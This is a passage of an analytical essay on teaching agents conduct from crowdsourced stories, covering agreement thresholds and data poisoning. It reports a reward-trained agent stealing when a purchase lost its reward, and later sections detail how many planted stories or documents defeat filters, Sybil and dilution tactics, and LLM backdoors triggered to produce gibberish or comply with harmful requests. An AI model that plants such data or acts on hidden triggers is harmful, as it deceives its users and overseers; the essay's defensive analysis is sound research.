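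To reward the events in the stories, Quixote has to match them to the 97 actions. It compares the sentences in each event with a short label for each action and counts the two as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It then deletes any event that has no match.

| Similarity threshold | Distinct plots left | Nodes in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | the police play no part |
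| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | close to the result with matches made by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

This measures how closely the wording of an event resembles the name of an action, so it is not an agreement threshold. Even if all 60 people had written that John felt nervous, Quixote would delete the event because it has no action called "feel nervous", but it would keep an event with the minimum support if the wording was close enough to an action's name.

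However, both thresholds can affect the agent in the same way, by leaving a correct event without a reward. The agent sometimes learns to include the event anyway. With a threshold of 0.7, Quixote found no match for Sally taking money from the register or for the police arriving, yet the agent learned to include both, presumably because later rewards depended on them.

The rewards in Robbery World start from 2 instead of 10, and Harrison and colleagues weight them by similarity rather than support. Support therefore affects only whether the cleaning removes an event.

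In every run with stories, the agent completed a sequence of events that the filtered stories contained. Harrison and colleagues call this behaviour "consistent", and it shows that the rewards work. But this standard is easy to meet, as they partly acknowledge, because even the odd performance with the gun at 0.6 counts as consistent. Consistency also doesn't show whether the filter kept the right events. To test that, they would have needed to train agents on unfiltered stories or at several agreement thresholds and have people judge the results.

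### Is common conduct acceptable conduct?

In the trained simulation, John behaves like a typical bank robber, and so commits a crime. Georgia Tech described Quixote as rewarding an agent that "acts like the protagonist in a story", and here the protagonist is the robber. This is fine for a video game, which is what Harrison and colleagues had in mind, but it is a problem for the broader hope that agents will learn human values from stories.

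In a comment reproduced in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Mark Riedl denied that Quixote had learned the lesson "do not steal" and said that it "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories it was provided." The removal experiments support him, because an agent that had learned a rule against theft wouldn't start stealing when one purchase lost its reward.

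There is still a decent case for learning from common conduct. Nearly everyone who describes a trip to the pharmacy mentions the customer paying, so an agent can learn to pay without anybody writing a rule about it. Riedl argued in Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read* that it is too hard, if not impossible, to list everything an AI shouldn't do. Typical behaviour on routine errands is usually decent, and an agent that copies it is much better than one that robs the pharmacy to save time.

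An event's support doesn't measure whether people approve of it. Suppose 40 of 50 drivers describe speeding up when the traffic light turns yellow. Speeding up would earn 8 points, and stopping would earn −1 if too few people mentioned it. The drivers might all agree that stopping is right, but they were asked only how a drive normally goes.

Riedl also told Vice that he was "very uncomfortable with curation". He wanted to include everything from the Bible to science fiction, since more examples make it easier to find "that average behavior". Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist interviewed for the same article, thought filtering the stories was unavoidable and expected people to make judgments at every point in developing such a system.

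Moreno seems right about Quixote. Somebody chooses the activity, asks for a typical case and sets the agreement threshold. Riedl worried that leaving out stories about antiheroes would give a false picture of society, but a filter that selects for average behaviour will remove most of what makes an antihero unusual. Adding more stories doesn't prevent this if the threshold is a share of the total.

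Average behaviour also gives little guidance in highly unusual circumstances. According to Vice, Riedl and Harrison warned in their paper that "it is possible that extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior". One such circumstance in Pharmacy World would be two failed examinations with no weak drugs for sale.

More recent work still uses stories to reward the way an agent performs a task. *Story Shaping* (2023) reports changes in behaviour that people could notice, with no loss in task completion. It suggests using the method to teach social norms and shape the personas of game characters, among other uses. A game character may well be a villain, so whether the agent learns good conduct still depends on the choice of stories.

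### Learning from labelled examples

A program can learn about acceptability more directly if somebody labels the conduct in the stories. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) found such labels in *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* in which Gallant behaves properly in everyday situations and Goofus behaves improperly.

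The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They labelled Gallant's actions acceptable and Goofus's unacceptable, and replaced the names with pronouns so that a program couldn't rely on the names. They trained several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the other half.

An action doesn't have to appear a minimum number of times here. If Gallant told a waiter about an allergy in a single panel, that would be enough to label the action positive. With Quixote, several people would have to mention it.

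The best program was a version of the language model BERT that the researchers had trained further on the strip. It classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, while 20 people averaged 81.8%. But the people had to say whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which depends on what is typical. Hardly anyone would be surprised by a child who refuses to share a toy, for example, even though the child is behaving badly. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the program understood manners better than the people did.

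Frazier and colleagues also tested the programs on two other collections. Five people labelled each item, using the same question as before. The first collection came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and had 900 items after the researchers removed overtly racist and misogynistic material. They kept the 555 items on which at least four of the five labels agreed. The second collection contained 800 events from summaries of science fiction shows and films. Here they kept only the 445 items on which all five labels agreed.

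These rules are agreement thresholds too, but they depend on how many people judge an action the same way, not how many mention it. An action that occurs only once in the collection can therefore pass. The rules filter out actions that people disagree about, removing 38% of the *Plotto* items and 44% of the science fiction items. The looser rule is less strict than it sounds, because even if opinion on an action were evenly split, a random group of five people would have at most one dissenter 37.5% of the time.

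The programs were much less impressive outside the comic strip. Readers can use the published accuracy, precision and recall to calculate how common each label was in the test items, and so how well a program would do by always giving the more common answer.

| Test items | Always giving the commoner answer | Best program trained only on the strip | Best after extra training on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
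| *Goofus & Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the program trained only on the strip was no more accurate than a constant guess. It had learned something, since it scored 0.34 on a correlation measure where a constant guess scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Still, Frazier and colleagues call the result a strong prior, which seems generous. The tests also exclude the contested items, which are presumably the hardest.

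Frazier and colleagues propose using the classifier as a starting bias for an agent that learns its task in another way. Others have since used language models trained on social common sense to restrict agents in text adventure games to socially acceptable actions.

A classifier could help prevent the theft in Pharmacy World. When the purchase was missing from the tree, the agent lost 2 points for buying and 1 for stealing. If the classifier detected the theft and subtracted more than one additional point, the agent would pay even though no story event rewarded paying.

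This would require the classifier to recognise theft reliably, but it judges each sentence without knowing what came before. "He takes the money" could describe a robbery or an ordinary withdrawal. Frazier and colleagues point out that the strip reflects American norms, and warn that somebody could swap the labels to make a program that favours bad conduct.

The classifier would help less with Dev's allergy. It might well label telling the waiter as acceptable, but the agent will keep quiet as long as that action still loses a point.

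## How much random error does a threshold remove?

Quixote rewards only events that survive the filter, and whether a rare event survives depends partly on luck. If Li and colleagues had paid a different 60 people to describe a bank robbery, some events would have gained a mention and others would have lost one. A short calculation shows how often this luck changes the result.

### The chance that an event survives

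Suppose *n* people write their accounts independently, and each has the same probability *p* of including a particular event. The filter keeps the event if at least *k* accounts contain it. The number of accounts with the event then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin:

P(kept) = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

The sum runs over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, so it adds up all the ways of falling short.

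The filter can make two mistakes. It can keep a slip, with probability P(kept), or drop a true event, with probability 1 − P(kept). A true event is one that belongs in a model of the activity, however few people mention it.

For the bank robbery, *n* is 60 and *k* is 4. If 1% of writers make a particular slip, there is a 54.7% chance that no account contains it, 33.2% that exactly one does, 9.9% that exactly two do and 1.9% that exactly three do. These add up to 99.7%, so the slip reaches the threshold about 0.3% of the time.

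| Share of writers who include the event | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 35% | 65% |
| 1 in 15 | 57% | 43% |
| 10% | 86% | 14% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

(The percentages here and below are calculations from the formula, not measurements. They assume that the accounts are independent and that the program groups every sentence correctly.)

So the threshold reliably removes a slip that one person in a hundred makes, but it also often removes a true event that one person in twenty mentions. The cutoff is gradual. An event that one writer in 15 tends to mention will appear in four of 60 accounts on average, which meets the threshold, but it still goes missing 43% of the time.

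Two teams that each collected 60 stories would disagree 46% of the time about whether to keep an event with a 5% mention rate. Even "wait in line", which six of the 60 robbery stories mentioned, would miss the threshold in about one of every seven fresh sets of 60 stories if its real rate is 10%.

### Many possible slips

Any particular slip rarely passes the threshold, but people can make many different ones. Suppose there are 100 possible slips and 1% of writers make each, so the average account contains one. If each slip has a 0.0031 chance of passing, the expected number that pass is 100 × 0.0031, or about 0.3. The chance that at least one passes is about 27% if the slips are independent. With 200 possible slips at the same rate, both the average number per account and the expected number that pass double.

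How the slips are spread matters more than how many people make. In each row below, the average account contains exactly one slip.

| Possible slips | Share of writers who make each | Expected number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |

Careless writers are therefore not much of a problem if they make different mistakes. Far more errors pass the threshold when many writers make the same few mistakes, even if each account is just as accurate as before.

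### Collecting more accounts

Li and colleagues suggested asking the crowd for more stories to recover the orderings missing from their graph. With *k* fixed, collecting more stories would also restore rare events, but it would restore slips too.

| Accounts | Threshold | 1% slip survives | 5% event dropped | 10% event dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0.3% | 65% | 14% |
| 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 14% | 0.2% |
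| 600 | 4 | 85% | almost never | almost never |
| 600 | 18 | 0.005% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 600 | 40 | almost never | 96% | 0.2% |

Doubling the collection seems worthwhile, because the 5% event now usually survives and the slip still gets through only about one time in 30. At 600 accounts, a threshold of four removes few such slips, since we would expect six people to make the same one. Of 100 such slips, about 85 would end up in the model.

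Raising the threshold to 40 keeps the original share of one in 15. This threshold almost always removes the slip, but it also removes the 5% event 96% of the time, up from 65%, because chance matters less in a larger collection.

The threshold of 18, or 3% of accounts, does well on everything in the table. With 600 accounts, the counts for a 1% slip and a 5% event hardly overlap, so a threshold can sit between them. With 60 accounts, the counts overlap too much for that. This separation is the main benefit of collecting more accounts, but it depends on true events being mentioned more often than slips.

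### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct.
- The majority decides.
- Whether one person is right is independent of whether anyone else is.
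- Everyone has the same probability of being right, and it is above 1/2.

The majority's chance of being right therefore rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is more than half, as the group grows.

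This suits a question such as "Does a diner normally pay?", which everyone answers with a yes or a no. Storytellers just write down what comes to mind, so leaving an event out doesn't mean they think it doesn't normally happen. *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings* (2013), a paper on learning scripts from crowdsourced descriptions, gives the example of making coffee, where a writer may not bother to mention going to the coffee machine. Writers also choose different levels of detail. One describes putting coffee in the filter, and another covers the whole process in a single step.

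If we count silence as a no, the theorem can work in reverse, so that adding writers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose 40% of writers mention a true event. The other 60% count as votes against it, so each writer is more likely to be wrong than right. A majority rule then keeps the event about 25% of the time with 11 accounts, and only about 2% of the time with 101. Something like this probably explains why the strictest restaurant script that Bower and colleagues built did not include leaving a tip.

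The theorem still supports a weaker principle, that the share of accounts containing an event settles near *p* as the collection grows, whatever *p* is. A filter can therefore set its threshold far below half, as in the example of 18 accounts out of 600. This requires true events to be more common than errors, which is a much easier condition to meet than having most people mention them.

Orderings come closer to a yes-or-no question, because a writer who mentions both events has to put one before the other. But orderings that each have majority support can still contradict each other. Suppose 60 people describe the same three errands. Twenty go to the bank, then the baker, then the post office; 20 go to the baker, then the post office, then the bank; and 20 go to the post office, then the bank, then the baker. Forty accounts put the bank before the baker, 40 put the baker before the post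 office, and 40 put the post office before the bank. A program that accepted all three orderings would have a loop in which no errand could come first. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet met the same difficulty when he tried to extend his method to three or more alternatives.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

A higher threshold lets through fewer errors and drops more true events, so the right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *a* be the cost of keeping one error and *b* the cost of dropping one true event. Then

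expected cost = *a* × (expected errors kept) + *b* × (expected true events dropped)

As an illustration, take 60 accounts, 100 possible slips at 1% each, and 20 rare but true events that 5% of writers mention.

| Threshold | Errors kept | True events dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 16.4 |

If keeping an error and dropping a true event are equally bad, the best threshold in this example is three, with about 10.6 mistakes in total. The best threshold rises to four if keeping an error is ten times as bad as dropping a true event, and falls to two if dropping a true event is ten times as bad. A designer who chooses four is treating a kept error as between about 2.4 and 12 times as bad as a dropped true event. I doubt many designers have that ratio in mind when they choose a threshold.

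The same reasoning gives a rule for a single event. If true events have a mention rate of *t* and errors a rate of *e*, an event with support *s* is worth keeping when

(*t* / *e*)^*s* · ((1 − *t*) / (1 − *e*))^(*n* − *s*) > (*a* / *b*) · (possible errors / true events)

The left side measures how much better the count fits a true event than a slip. In the example it is 12 for three mentions and 62 for four, and each further mention multiplies it by about 5.2. A tenfold change in the relative harm of the two kinds of error therefore moves the best threshold by only one or two accounts, so a rough estimate of that harm is enough.

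However, a single threshold for the whole collection treats the loss of every event as equally serious, even though losing the record of Dev's allergy could kill him and losing the song that Ben heard would do no harm.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

The rates in that example are invented, and a designer will rarely know the real ones. But the designer can set the threshold directly from a sample of output that people have checked. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes how to do this for claims in a language model's answers. For each checked answer, the method records the highest score that any false claim received. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold, where *m* is the number of checked answers and *α* is the share of answers that may still contain a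 false claim.

A designer could do the same with scripts. Suppose people have checked the events for 19 activities, each with 60 accounts, and the designer will tolerate a false event in 10% of new activities. For each checked activity, the designer counts the accounts that mention the best-supported false event, then takes the 18th smallest of the 19 counts, since ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If that count is five, the filter should require six accounts. The guarantee holds only if new activities resemble the checked ones. It covers only the false events that get through, so a threshold can meet it and still drop most of the rare true events.

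*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) tested this approach on GPT-4, using the frequency of each claim as its score. Correctness rose by 20–50% in some cases, while the method kept most of the claims. The method came close to its targets on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, but results for individual calibration samples had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

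### Precision and recall in practice

Precision is the share of kept items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the filter keeps. Some of the clearest measurements come from language models, where researchers can collect many answers to one question and check them against a reference list. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped matching items, and kept groups that reached a count threshold. The results below are for ChatGPT on questions that ask for a list.

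| Method | Items per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, unfiltered | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One answer, without its poorly supported items | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| Well-supported items from all 50 answers | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| The same number of groups, chosen at random | 7.1 | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Support clearly carries information, since choosing groups by support gave about twice the precision of choosing them at random. As expected, filtering a single answer slightly raised precision and slightly lowered recall. Merging all 50 answers improved both precision and recall over the unfiltered answer, because it added correct items that any one answer had missed.

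The 50 answers together contained about 40% of the correct items, but the filtered list had only 20.5%, so the filter still removed about half of the correct items the model had found. More than three-quarters of the items it kept were wrong according to the reference list. The binomial model predicts better results for 50 independent writers with scattered errors, but these answers all came from one model. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that when errors are correlated, extra reports reduce only the independent part of the error.

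Thirukovalluru and colleagues also tried fewer answers, lowering the agreement threshold in proportion. Performance levelled off after about 20 answers. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) later used the same kind of threshold to score a model's answers, on the hypothesis that frequent information is more factual than rare information.

There is less evidence from script learning itself. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) studied how 1,100 people told the story of Cinderella or described their daily routines. To list the typical events, they kept those that appeared in at least seven of ten runs of a language model. This tests whether the model's answer is stable, not how many people mentioned an event. Their programs assigned sentences to the chosen events with over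 80% accuracy, but a program can recognise the listed events accurately even if the list omits an important one.

*Learning to predict script events from domain-specific text* (Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing a threshold on stories. The researchers took 143 accounts of terrible meals from the website Dinners from Hell, removed one restaurant-related event at a time, and had programs predict the missing event. A setting called the document threshold moved events that appeared in too few stories to the bottom of the list of predictions. The researchers tried thresholds from one to five in combination with several other settings, and the best combinations always used a threshold of three, four or five.

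The best program overall used a threshold of five. It ranked the missing event among its top 50 guesses 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a list of events ordered by frequency. It did better than the list on two other measures, which reward placing the right event nearer the top. Because Rudinger and colleagues varied all the settings together, the threshold's own contribution isn't clear. Five was the highest value they tried, so a stricter threshold might have done better.

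## How well does agreement stop planted stories?

The calculations so far assume that people make mistakes independently. An attacker who plants a story chooses the mistake and can repeat it in the next story, so the binomial formula no longer applies. The relevant measure is instead how many stories the attacker needs to plant.

### Who plants the stories

Suppose Eli wants the system to learn that diners leave without paying, and the threshold is four accounts.

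Eli is unlikely to get a planted event past the filter with only one story, because the event has a support of one and the filter drops it. He can do slightly better by repeating a mistake that honest people also make. With 60 honest stories, a mistake that 1% of writers make reaches four accounts about 0.3% of the time, and Eli's story raises that to about 2.2%.

This holds only if the filter counts writers. Scheherazade's minimum group size counts sentences, so in principle Eli could describe slipping out in four different sentences of the same story and form a group by himself. A person correcting the groups might notice, but counting each author once per event is safer.

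Eli can also sign up under several names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Identity checks and a limit of one story per person make each extra name harder to get. (The limit also helps with an honest worker who writes far too many stories.) But if Eli does get four names, he can submit four stories that agree.

A coordinated group can plant a story without using false names. If Eli persuades three friends to write the same thing, all four are real people with one story each, so they pass every identity check.

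Against multiple names or a group, then, agreement only sets a price.

### The price of an event

Let *n* be the number of honest stories, none of which mentions the event, and *m* the number of planted stories, all of which do. The event's share of the enlarged collection is

share = *m* / (*n* + *m*)

The planted stories appear in the denominator too, because they also make the collection larger. With a share threshold *t*, the attacker needs *m* / (*n* + *m*) ≥ *t*, which rearranges to

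*m* ≥ *t* · *n* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 1 in 15, the attacker needs *n* / 14 stories, rounded up. For a count threshold of 4, the attacker needs four stories regardless of *n*.

| Honest stories | Planted stories needed, count threshold of 4 | Planted stories needed, share threshold of 1 in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 5 |
| 120 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 4 | 43 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 429 |

With 60 stories, an attacker must plant about as many stories to meet a share threshold as to meet a fixed one. With 6,000, the share threshold requires more than a hundred times as many. Collecting more stories therefore protects against planting only if the threshold rises with the collection.

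None of these attacks would take much money. Li and colleagues paid roughly 60 cents a story, so an attacker who planted 43 would earn about $26 if the researchers accepted them all. The harder part is finding the extra names or people.

Honest mistakes further reduce the number of planted stories needed. If two of 60 honest writers already mention the event by mistake, two planted stories are enough to meet the count threshold, and three are enough to meet the share threshold.

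### Deleting an event by leaving it out

Planted stories that omit an event can push it below a share threshold, but not below a count threshold. If *h* of *n* honest stories mention the event, adding *m* planted stories that omit it reduces its share to *h* / (*n* + *m*). The event falls below the threshold *t* once *m* exceeds *h* / *t* − *n*.

Six of the 60 bank-robbery stories mentioned waiting in line. Under a share threshold of 1 in 15, 31 planted stories that don't mention waiting would remove it. A single such story, which even the lone attacker can supply, would remove an event with exactly four mentions. A core event is much safer. If 48 of 60 people mention paying, the attacker needs 661 stories to remove it.

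Dilution is also hard to spot, because the planted stories needn't contain anything false. They can be sensible accounts of a bank robbery in which nobody queues. Dilution wouldn't work against a count threshold, because adding stories never reduces a count.

A designer therefore has to decide whether adding false events or deleting correct ones is the worse attack. Under a count threshold, extra accounts can't dilute a rare event, but anyone who plants four accounts can add a false one. If the threshold is a share instead, an attacker needs many accounts to add an event to a large collection, but can easily delete correct events that are near the threshold.

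### Orderings are cheaper

Only stories that mention both events count towards the order of the two, so the attacker has fewer honest writers to outvote. In a collection of 60 stories, two unrelated events that each appear in 25 will appear together in about ten.

Suppose ten restaurant stories mention both telling the waiter about a nut allergy and ordering food, and eight of them put the warning first. Tp, the threshold for orderings, is a required share of 0.6, and the example leaves out the local relaxation that can restore some links below it. The attacker plants stories in which the diner orders first.

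| Planted stories | Warning first | Order first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | warning must come first |
| 3 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | warning must come first |
| 4 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | either order allowed |
| 10 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | either order allowed |
| 11 | 8 of 21 (38%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | order must come first |

An attacker needs four planted stories to remove the order of events and eleven to reverse it, so that the diner warns the waiter after placing an order. If Tp is instead a threshold on the coin-toss confidence, the attacker needs five to remove the order of events but only nine to reverse it, because a small majority is enough to pass at that sample size.

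More honest stories help here because the test compares the two orders. If Tp is a share, then with 100 honest stories that contain both events and the same 80% majority, the attacker would need to plant 34 stories to remove the ordering and 101 to reverse it. But two rare events may appear together in only ten stories, even in a large collection.

Mutual exclusions are vulnerable for a similar reason. In the earlier example, 20 of 60 robbery stories had a note, another 20 had a gun, and none had both. Adding five planted stories with both would bring the mutual information just below the 0.05 threshold, and the system could then generate robberies in which John both hands over a note and pulls a gun.

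### From the plot graph to the agent

An agent may still not perform a planted event that gets into the graph, because in Quixote an event's support also sets the size of its reward. Five planted stories among 65 would make slipping out without paying worth 0.77 points, while paying would be worth 7.4 if 48 people mention it. If the two are alternatives that take equal effort, Eli needs 49 stories before the agent prefers to steal.

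Weighting by support offers little protection against an event that doesn't compete with other rewarded events. Suppose the five stories have the diner insult the waiter. If the agent can do this without giving up any other reward, it gains 0.77 points each time, so it will learn to insult the waiter at every meal.

### Certificates

When an event's support is known, a designer can reverse the arithmetic above to calculate how many planted stories could be added without changing the result, and print that number beside the event. For the event of paying, that number is 660 under the share threshold. Machine-learning researchers call such a number a certificate when they can prove that it holds for every possible attack of that size.

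Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provided an early one for poisoned training data. Their method splits the data into *k* partitions, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed calculation on each training example decides its partition, so adding an example can't move any of the others. One added or removed example therefore affects one partition, and at worst one vote. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the answer withstands about

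(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

changes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If 35 of 50 classifiers choose one answer and 15 another, nine changes can't reverse the result. A tenth could produce a tie, which a fixed rule might decide for the other answer.

Scheherazade doesn't quite meet this standard, even if it counts each author once, because planted sentences could join two groups or change which groups honest sentences are put in. The printed number would be a proper certificate only if the program matched each sentence to a fixed list of events without using the other stories.

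The certificate can't exceed half the number of partitions, which is a reason to use many. But each classifier then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs:

| Images | Partitions | Accuracy on clean data | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
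| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples per classifier. For the photographs, more partitions made both accuracy and the certificate worse. The last column counts only correctly classified images, so it can't reach half when accuracy is 44.52%. Tolerating nine changes in a training set of 50,000 is not much protection.

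*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors as well as ordinary mistakes, as long as the attacker has to plant them through the training data. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Partition voting may also have limited room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), it comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if it uses the most data-efficient learner, though this depends on an unproven conjecture.

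*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the individual classifiers to calculate how much damage changed labels can do, instead of assuming that one changed label flips a classifier's vote. With this calculation and robust classifiers, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than a very large number. The method covers only attacks on labels, and the exact calculation applies to very wide neural networks.

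### Certificates for language models

A language model generates one token, or word fragment, at a time, and changing an early token can change all the later ones. Many changes are harmless, as when "You should" becomes "To". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, meaning the output stays the same, from validity, meaning the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

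Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. One safe token gets 14 votes, another safe token gets five and a harmful token gets one. Changing five votes is enough to make the second safe token win, but the harmful token needs seven. A guarantee against the harmful token can therefore hold under more changed votes than a guarantee against any change in the winner.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small language model, 100 examples each. The median test case withstood 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is about the most that 500 votes allow. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Training therefore helped, but they would need to test a single model trained on all 50,000 examples to know how much splitting the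 data reduced accuracy. Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

They also trained 20 copies on human preferences between helpful and harmless answers. With 20 votes, the certificates cover at most nine changed examples. But when they manipulated a tenth of the preference data with a known attack, voting reduced the attack's success rate in every case, from 48.9% to 5.7% in one of the worst cases. Partition voting can evidently stop real attacks far larger than the ones it provably stops, although a better attack might do more damage.

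### Voting among retrieved documents

Many language models retrieve documents before answering, and an attacker can plant some of those documents. Retrieval resembles a story filter more closely than training does, because the model receives several accounts at once and has to identify what they agree on.

In Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the system, called RobustRAG, has the model answer the question once from each retrieved passage. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, which closes the loophole of the four sentences. It keeps keywords whose count is at least

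min(*α* · *n*, *β*)

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes its final answer from the surviving keywords alone. For short answers, *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 3, so the rule is a share threshold of one in five for up to 15 answers and a count threshold of three after that. A collection of stories that used this rule would stop getting more expensive to attack once it passed 15 accounts. It matters less here because the system retrieves only ten passages.

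On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with clean passages, compared with 69% for the undefended system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would be correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. The other 33% that RobustRAG answered correctly have no such proof, which doesn't mean an attack on them would succeed. Much of the difficulty comes from keywords just below the threshold, which one planted passage can lift over it. When five of the ten passages are planted, the guarantee covers no questions. Higher thresholds strengthened the guarantee but also removed more correct keywords.

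*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority vote over combinations of passages instead. By default, the system takes eight passages and considers all 56 combinations of three. It looks for the tightest cluster, by meaning, that contains more than half of the combinations, and builds its answer from the combination at the centre. If most combinations are free of planted text, the system guarantees a limit on how far the combined meaning can move. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 are clean, but with two only 20 are, so the guarantee covers at most one planted passage in eight. Even within that limit, a small movement might still produce a wrong answer.

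In tests with about 20% planted passages, PRA-RAG kept the attack's success at or below 3% on both models in the main comparison. The cost on clean data depended heavily on the model:

| Accuracy on clean passages, Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61% | 67% |
| RobustRAG, as retested by Tan and colleagues | 67% | 48% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 53% |

Voting can reduce performance, even though the news questions alone might suggest otherwise. With Vicuna, RobustRAG lost 19 percentage points and PRA-RAG lost 14.

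Planted documents can also agree with each other, and Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAGSentinel* that this is a problem for defences that check consistency. Their alternative measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model, subtracts what all the documents have in common, and removes those that lie far from the majority. They prove that this removes every planted document if planted documents are in the minority and lie far enough from the honest ones. As Quan and colleagues acknowledge, not every false document has to lie far from the true ones, and a designer can't check the distance without knowing which documents are false.

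### Two hundred and fifty documents

All these defences limit how many sources an attacker controls, so it matters whether that number grows with the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

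The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The number of planted examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

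Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours may take more documents to plant. Further training on clean text weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that companies normally add.

These experiments did not test a story filter. Training has no explicit agreement threshold, but in them it behaved somewhat like a count threshold between 100 and 250. This is worrying for a designer who hopes that honest material will drown out planted material as the collection grows. A count threshold on stories has the same weakness, because the number of planted accounts needed to pass it stays fixed however large the collection gets. With a share threshold, that number rises with the collection, but a share threshold only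 makes sense among accounts of the same activity. Hardly anything appears in one in 15 of all web pages, so applying that threshold to a whole training set would delete nearly everything.

Even when many accounts describe the same activity, few may cover the situation an attacker targets. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that clean documents hardly ever contain, so there is little clean evidence about what should follow it. Rare situations in a story collection may be vulnerable in the same way. If only four of 600 pharmacy stories mention two failed examinations, an attacker who wants to change what the customer does next has to outvote only those four honest writers.

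Partition voting could in principle certify a model against 250 planted documents, but it would need at least 500 partitions. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each partition would have about 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

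## Which legitimate practices and correct actions are lost?

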